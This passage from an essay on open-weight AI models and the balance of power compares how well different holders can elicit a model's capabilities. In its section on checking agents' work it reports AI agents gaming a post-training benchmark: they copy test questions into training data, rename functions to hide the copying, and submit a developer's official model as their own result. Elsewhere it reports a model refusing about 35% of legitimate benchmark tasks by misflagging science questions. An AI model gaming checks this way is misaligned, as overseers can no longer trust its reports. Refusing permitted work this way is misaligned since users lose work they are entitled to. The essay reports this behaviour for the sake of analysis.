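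An older open model shows an even larger effect. In the tests by Rank and colleagues, GLM-4.7 scored 7.5% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, no better than the untouched base models. *TrainExplorer* lists the same model at 33.4% in a system called ANDES. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), ANDES gives an agent a tool for generating training data and uses diagnostic reports to decide what data to make next. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different research groups, but the difference is too large to be a measurement artifact. An agent that elicits other models evidently needs good elicitation itself, and a holder that picks the wrong scaffold may spend money without gaining anything.

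The best scores are still below the developers' 51.1%. TrainExplorer beat the official versions at function calling (92% against 85%) and came fairly close on school mathematics (78% against 87%), but it was far behind on competition mathematics (11% against 29%) and creative writing (35% against 70%). For general use, a holder would do better to download the official version for free.

The benchmark doesn't show how much an agent could add to that official version, which most holders would want to know. Every run starts from a base model, because the aim is to measure how much of the developers' work an agent can reproduce. The benchmark also covers only models with up to 4 billion parameters. On a model as large as GLM-5.2, mistakes such as the six-hour run that timed out would waste much more compute.

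### Checking the agent's work

PostTrainBench also gives each agent a ready-made test, which a holder with an unusual task would have to write. The agent may then find ways to raise its score without improving the model. Rank and colleagues found 23 cases in one group of runs where agents contaminated training data or used forbidden models. Opus 4.6, the best agent in their comparison, was responsible for 12 of these in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training data, and in one case renamed the functions in them, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5, an open model, trained repeatedly on all 448 questions of the science test.

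GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that raised Gemma-3-4B's score on the function-calling test to 89%, often trained on the test's answers, possibly because the public dataset labels them as training data. The 89% run passed the cheating check, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge can miss violations.

Kimi K2.5 failed to produce a working model and submitted the developer's official version instead. A holder who only wanted a good model might not mind, but would wrongly believe that its own training had worked.

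A small holder can protect itself from most of this by hiding some test questions from the agent. This takes little technical skill, but it does require someone who can write good questions and answers. The holder therefore still needs a person who knows the subject, even if it no longer needs one who knows how to train models.

### Depending on a closed agent

In early 2026 the best agents on PostTrainBench all ran on closed models. The strongest open model, GLM-5, scored 13.9%, compared with 23.2% for Opus 4.6. A holder that wanted good automated elicitation for its open model therefore had to pay to use a closed model from a company that might see the holder as a competitor.

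An AI developer can deliberately weaken its model's answers without telling users. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that did this when it detected requests about frontier AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest from researchers, including the open-model developer Nathan Lambert, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible.

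Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 explains that such requests now go to a less powerful model, Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic's apps tell the user when this happens. The safeguard targets work such as designing AI chips and building systems for large-scale pre-training, so it probably wouldn't affect a firm that fine-tunes a small model on one chip. But Anthropic's terms also forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and a holder that plans to sell or publish its improved model might have to ask a lawyer what counts as competing.

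Hidden weakening of an agent would be particularly damaging to elicitation, because the fine-tuned model would score lower and the holder would likely attribute the low score to the open-weight model rather than to the agent. The effect could be large, since Sonnet 4.5 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold.

A holder that looks only at the finished work might miss a switch to another model, even when the service records it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outside evaluators ran Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of them, flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Opus 4.8 took over partway through, and the notice appeared in a separate log entry instead of the response. The evaluators noticed the switch and reported the mixed results separately.

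The same article reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because a requirement would have let Anthropic keep them. A firm faces the same choice before it lets a closed agent train a model on confidential data.

Access to AI agents can also depend on the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still describes safeguards that prevent the general-use version from doing some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A small security company with an open model may therefore be unable to use the best agent for the work it needs.

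The scores from late 2026 make this dependence look less serious. In Claude Code, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.0% on PostTrainBench, within a point of Opus 4.8, and TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 scored higher than any closed model in the comparison. However, the comparison used TrainExplorer's scaffold only with GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol might score even higher in that scaffold, and the comparison left out newer closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

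A holder that uses GLM-5.2 as its agent can rent the model from one of several hosting services instead of running it on its own machines, and can switch services if the terms change. As AISI points out, a developer can't alter or withdraw an open model once people have the weights. The scaffold could be harder to get. Until the code promised in *TrainExplorer* is published, a small holder would have to rebuild the system from the paper's description.

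*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes another approach that may eventually make such scaffolds less necessary. It generates many practice tasks in post-training, which developers can use to train the skill into a model's weights. If someone successfully trains an open model this way and publishes it, a holder could download an agent that can already fine-tune other models.

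## What the difference means for the balance of power

If a government gets far more from an AI model than its opponents do, the opponents gain little protection from having the same model. Supporters of open weights often argue that wide access to AI would stop any one group from using it to dominate everyone else. This argument depends on what each holder can get its copy to do.

### The argument for widely held weights

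In July 2023, when governments were discussing whether to license the development of powerful models, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that licensing would divide people into two groups. Most would use a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while the staff of a few companies could fine-tune the full model, study its internal activity and change its weights. They could also use it to build the next model faster, so their lead would grow.

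Howard expected people who wanted power to respond to restricted access by stealing a model, spending about $100 million to train one, or getting jobs at the organisations that had one. A few groups might then become more powerful than any state. Howard preferred to give everyone full access, because he thought most people would use it to create things and protect others.

In August 2026, Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar case in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, and thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta has a commercial interest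 in the argument, since it plans to start releasing open models again.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by more than a hundred companies and organisations, says that competition from open models keeps the gains of AI from concentrating "in a few hands".

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the underlying worry that the leaders of a company or a government might be able to seize power if they alone had access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking or military planning.

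### From having a model to using it well

Put as a series of steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A group could seize power if its AI could do much more than anyone else's.
2. Releasing a model's weights gives many other people the same model.
3. Those people get the model to perform well enough to resist the group, for example by fixing the software flaws it would exploit.
4. The group no longer has a decisive advantage.

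Releasing a model's weights guarantees only that people can have the file. They can't use the model to resist anyone unless some of them can also elicit its capabilities.

Sometimes a few skilled users can get enough out of an open model to benefit everyone. If one team uses it to find a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix the flaw for everybody. Legal disputes are different, because a tenant can't win a case with a brief that somebody else's model wrote for another case. A rich firm can also pay experts to pick the best of many drafts, which a tenant can't afford. So in Zuckerberg's own example of the lawyers, equal access to a model is unlikely to give people equal chances in court.

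*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that open weights alone don't spread power, and that people would also need a collective say over the data, computing power and documentation behind a model. Even the companies that signed the open letter seem to accept that weights are not enough, since they ask governments to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models. Of these, shared test tasks would probably help small holders most with elicitation.

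### Defenders with more computing power

Zuckerberg also assumes that some holders will get more from a model than others. He writes that law enforcement and the military will have more computing power than criminals, and so will get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". In 2024, TIME quoted him making much the same argument, that governments and institutions could "check bad actors with less compute" as long as everyone had similar models.

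In the same article, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, replied that not all large actors are benevolent. He expected the most authoritarian states to use open models to hold on to power. This seems to be the main weakness in Zuckerberg's argument, because if more computing power lets the police contain criminals who have the same model, it also helps a dictator contain the opposition.

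Zuckerberg could answer that a criminal usually works alone or in a small group, while millions of people might resist a dictator. By the formula for repeated attempts, the side that makes more attempts in total has the better chance of finding the best solution, no matter how many people make them. So a thousand small holders who make one attempt each could in principle match a government that makes a thousand. But they would need to work on the same problem with equally good scaffolds and share their results, which is hard for people who have to hide their work from that government.

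### Rich and poor holders of the same model

One way to judge the size of a rich holder's advantage is to convert it into months of AI progress. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the time horizon of the best models on AISI's hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI also estimated in February 2026 that, with the smaller budget, the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Then

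number of doublings = log₂(14 / 2) ≈ 2.8

equivalent progress = 2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

If that rate continued, a holder that always stopped at 2.5 million tokens would wait about 13 months for a model that could do within that limit what a richer holder's model can do today. This is only an illustration, but two other sets of figures give similar answers. The last row uses Lyptus Research's results, as reported by The Decoder, and Lyptus's own estimate of how fast the horizon doubles.

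| Models | Token budget | Time horizon | Doubling time | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, best current models | 2.5 million to 50 million | 2 to 14 hours | 4.7 months | 13 months |
| AISI, one recent leading model | 2.5 million to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 4.7 months | 12 months |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | 10 months |

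All three rows come from hacking tasks and closed models, and the gain could be much smaller elsewhere. On medical questions, for example, extra tokens in a single run brought almost no benefit.

The answer also depends heavily on the doubling time. Leaving any one model out of AISI's estimate gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would make the equivalent progress 12 to 14 months. With the 8-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, it would be 22 months. Two models released after the February estimate did much better than the trend, so the current figure may be lower than 13 months. The longest horizons are especially uncertain because they depend on only six tasks.

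The doubling time also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If this means that the horizon doubled about every 2.9 months with the larger budget, richer holders passed the 2-hour mark only about eight months ago. The poorer holder is then eight months behind, but will need 13 months to reach the richer holders' current level because its progress is slower.

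This advantage is cheap on a single task, since AISI's long runs cost about $10 on average, but ten thousand such runs would cost about $100,000. So where a program can check the work, a rich holder's main advantage may be the number of tasks it can afford. For example, a government could look for flaws in every computer system its opponents use, while the opponents could afford to check only their most important systems.

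The conversion covers only the token budget. AISI used a simple scaffold and did not retrain the models, so a holder with good engineers, private data and experts to judge the results might be further ahead than these figures suggest.

### Open models against better closed ones

A holder of an open model may also face a laboratory with a better model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity ability, scored as well as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier. AISI had earlier estimated a lag of 4–7 months. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

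Epoch AI measured the lag by looking back, so the eight months above is a fairer comparison than the 13. On hacking tasks, having a twentieth of the token budget seems to put a holder about as far behind as having the best open model instead of the best closed one. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different tests and scales.

Someone who runs an open model for longer might match someone who uses a better closed model on a small budget. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 probably gained about as much from extra tokens as the closed models it matched. But the laboratory that developed the closed model can usually afford the larger budget too. It also knows how it trained the model, can retrain it, and can use it without the safeguards that restrict customers. Better elicitation can make up for some of an open model's disadvantage, but a laboratory that elicits its better model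 equally well will still get more capability.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the lag of open models behind closed ones as useful. If closed models are about six months ahead and under control, people can use them to prepare for dangers from open models. AISI also sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

The time defenders have depends on the most skilled attackers, who will be the first to get dangerous performance from a new open model. AISI did no special elicitation on the open models it tested, so those attackers may be less far behind than its estimate suggests. In October 2026, for instance, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

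The essay adds that people who have an open model can use it but not improve on it. This claim is true if improving on the model means building a new leading one, but it is too strong for particular tasks. Databricks, for example, retrained an open model to match the best closed one in its tests of document search.

Holders of open weights have one advantage over a closed model's customers because nobody can take the model away from them. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers, as Riegler and colleagues describe. The government lifted the order on 30 June. For people trying to resist a powerful group, a weaker model that they can keep using may be more useful than a better one that the group can switch off.

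A company can also choose to restrict a model itself. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* cites Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 for AI development. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that many leaders of the top laboratories are thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system".

Running a model on one's own machines also keeps sensitive data away from other companies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A journalist investigating a government might need that privacy. But small holders have to rent the largest open models from a hosting company, and a government could order that company to cut off their access. A small holder may therefore have to choose between the best open model and one it fully controls.

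### Before and after a method spreads

When a developer releases an open model, everyone can download it on the same day, but they aren't equally ready to use it. A large team already has the chips, the scaffolds and the staff. Someone with little money may have to wait until a hosting company offers the model and other people publish good prompts and tools for it.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes what happens as such advances spread. The paper is about cheaper training, but its reasoning also applies to elicitation. It distinguishes an access effect, where more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect. In the second, everyone gets better performance for the same money, including those already ahead. In the paper's example, the biggest investor is the first to reach a new capability. A smaller one reaches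 it later, but by then the biggest investor's models can do substantially more.

A published scaffold should let a poor holder do what only experts could do before, but a rich holder can run the same scaffold with a newer model and a larger budget. AISI's results suggest that the rich holder often gains more, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. In its simulated attack on a company network, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a holder with a smaller budget would have failed even with the best scaffold.

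Other evidence suggests that the difference narrows. The first few dollars often buy most of the available improvement, and the price per token keeps falling. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so the holder of the newest model isn't ahead at everything.

Whether spreading an elicitation method reduces a rich holder's power depends on what a poorer holder needs to do. Once a charity has a model good enough to check a city's accounts, it loses nothing if the city has a better one. But a company defending its network against a skilled attacker needs to find the flaws first, so it matters how far the company is behind the attacker.

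According to Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer hardware match the best AI from a year or less earlier. That gives individuals a lot of capability. But if the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, it would have grown about sixfold in that year.

The delay could also matter a lot in a coup, because the group behind it may need its advantage only briefly. If a new model and a private scaffold put the group far ahead for three months, it doesn't help much if everyone else gets the scaffold in the fourth. Wide access is a better defence against a group that needs years to build power, since its opponents have time to learn the same methods.

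### Who should test, and what they should publish

A developer can't put a firm limit on what others will get from its model. Riegler and colleagues call this "the best case for access restriction", although they don't think restricting models is enough.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues for keeping the most capable of three tiers of models closed and allowing open weights for the other two. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, update its safeguards and cut off people who misuse it. People who download the weights can fine-tune the model or put it in an agent with tools, which are the main ways to elicit more capability from it, and the developer may never know.

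*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) replies that policies focused only on restriction may make AI use harder to see without reducing the risk in proportion. It points to DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025 despite severe restrictions on the chips it could buy.

Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions delay wider access to a capability, but they think the delay is short. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By 30 April AISI had found that another developer's model did about as well on expert hacking tasks, scoring 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%. In this case, another frontier developer, not a holder of open weights, ended Anthropic's exclusive hold on the capability.

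A large elicitation gap weakens the case for open weights in two ways. If skilled holders can get much more from a model than its developer did, the developer's safety tests are less reliable, and ordinary holders are less able to act as a check on powerful ones. A small gap makes the tests a better guide to the risks and lets more people make good use of the model. Even if the gap is large, closing the model wouldn't necessarily spread power more widely, since the developer would still have the model and everyone else would lose it.

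Tse and colleagues think a developer deciding whether to release a particular model has to consider its marginal risk, meaning what the release would add to existing risks, as well as the general benefits of openness. Testers can easily misjudge the marginal risk if they elicit one model's capabilities better than another's. A new model may look more dangerous than an older open one only because testers gave the new one a larger token budget.

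Riegler and colleagues recommend that developers publish test scores as lower bounds on capability and explain how they obtained them, so that others know what the developers did and didn't try. Developers of open models should do this testing before release, because they will have little control afterwards. Independent testers also need enough funding to try methods that the developers didn't.

They would also make the builder of a scaffold responsible for assessing what the whole system can do. European law doesn't clearly cover this. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, and most fine-tuning would also fall far below that threshold.

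The duty would apply to people who publish capability scores or rely on them, such as testers and companies choosing a model. Riegler and colleagues don't expect attackers to comply, so they still want restrictions on access.

Publishing the test conditions would also help small holders, who could copy the prompts, tools and token budgets that worked, as they already can with CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. Attackers can copy them too, and Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that open scaffolds make it easier to test models and to attack with them. They think careful assessment becomes more important as these tools spread.
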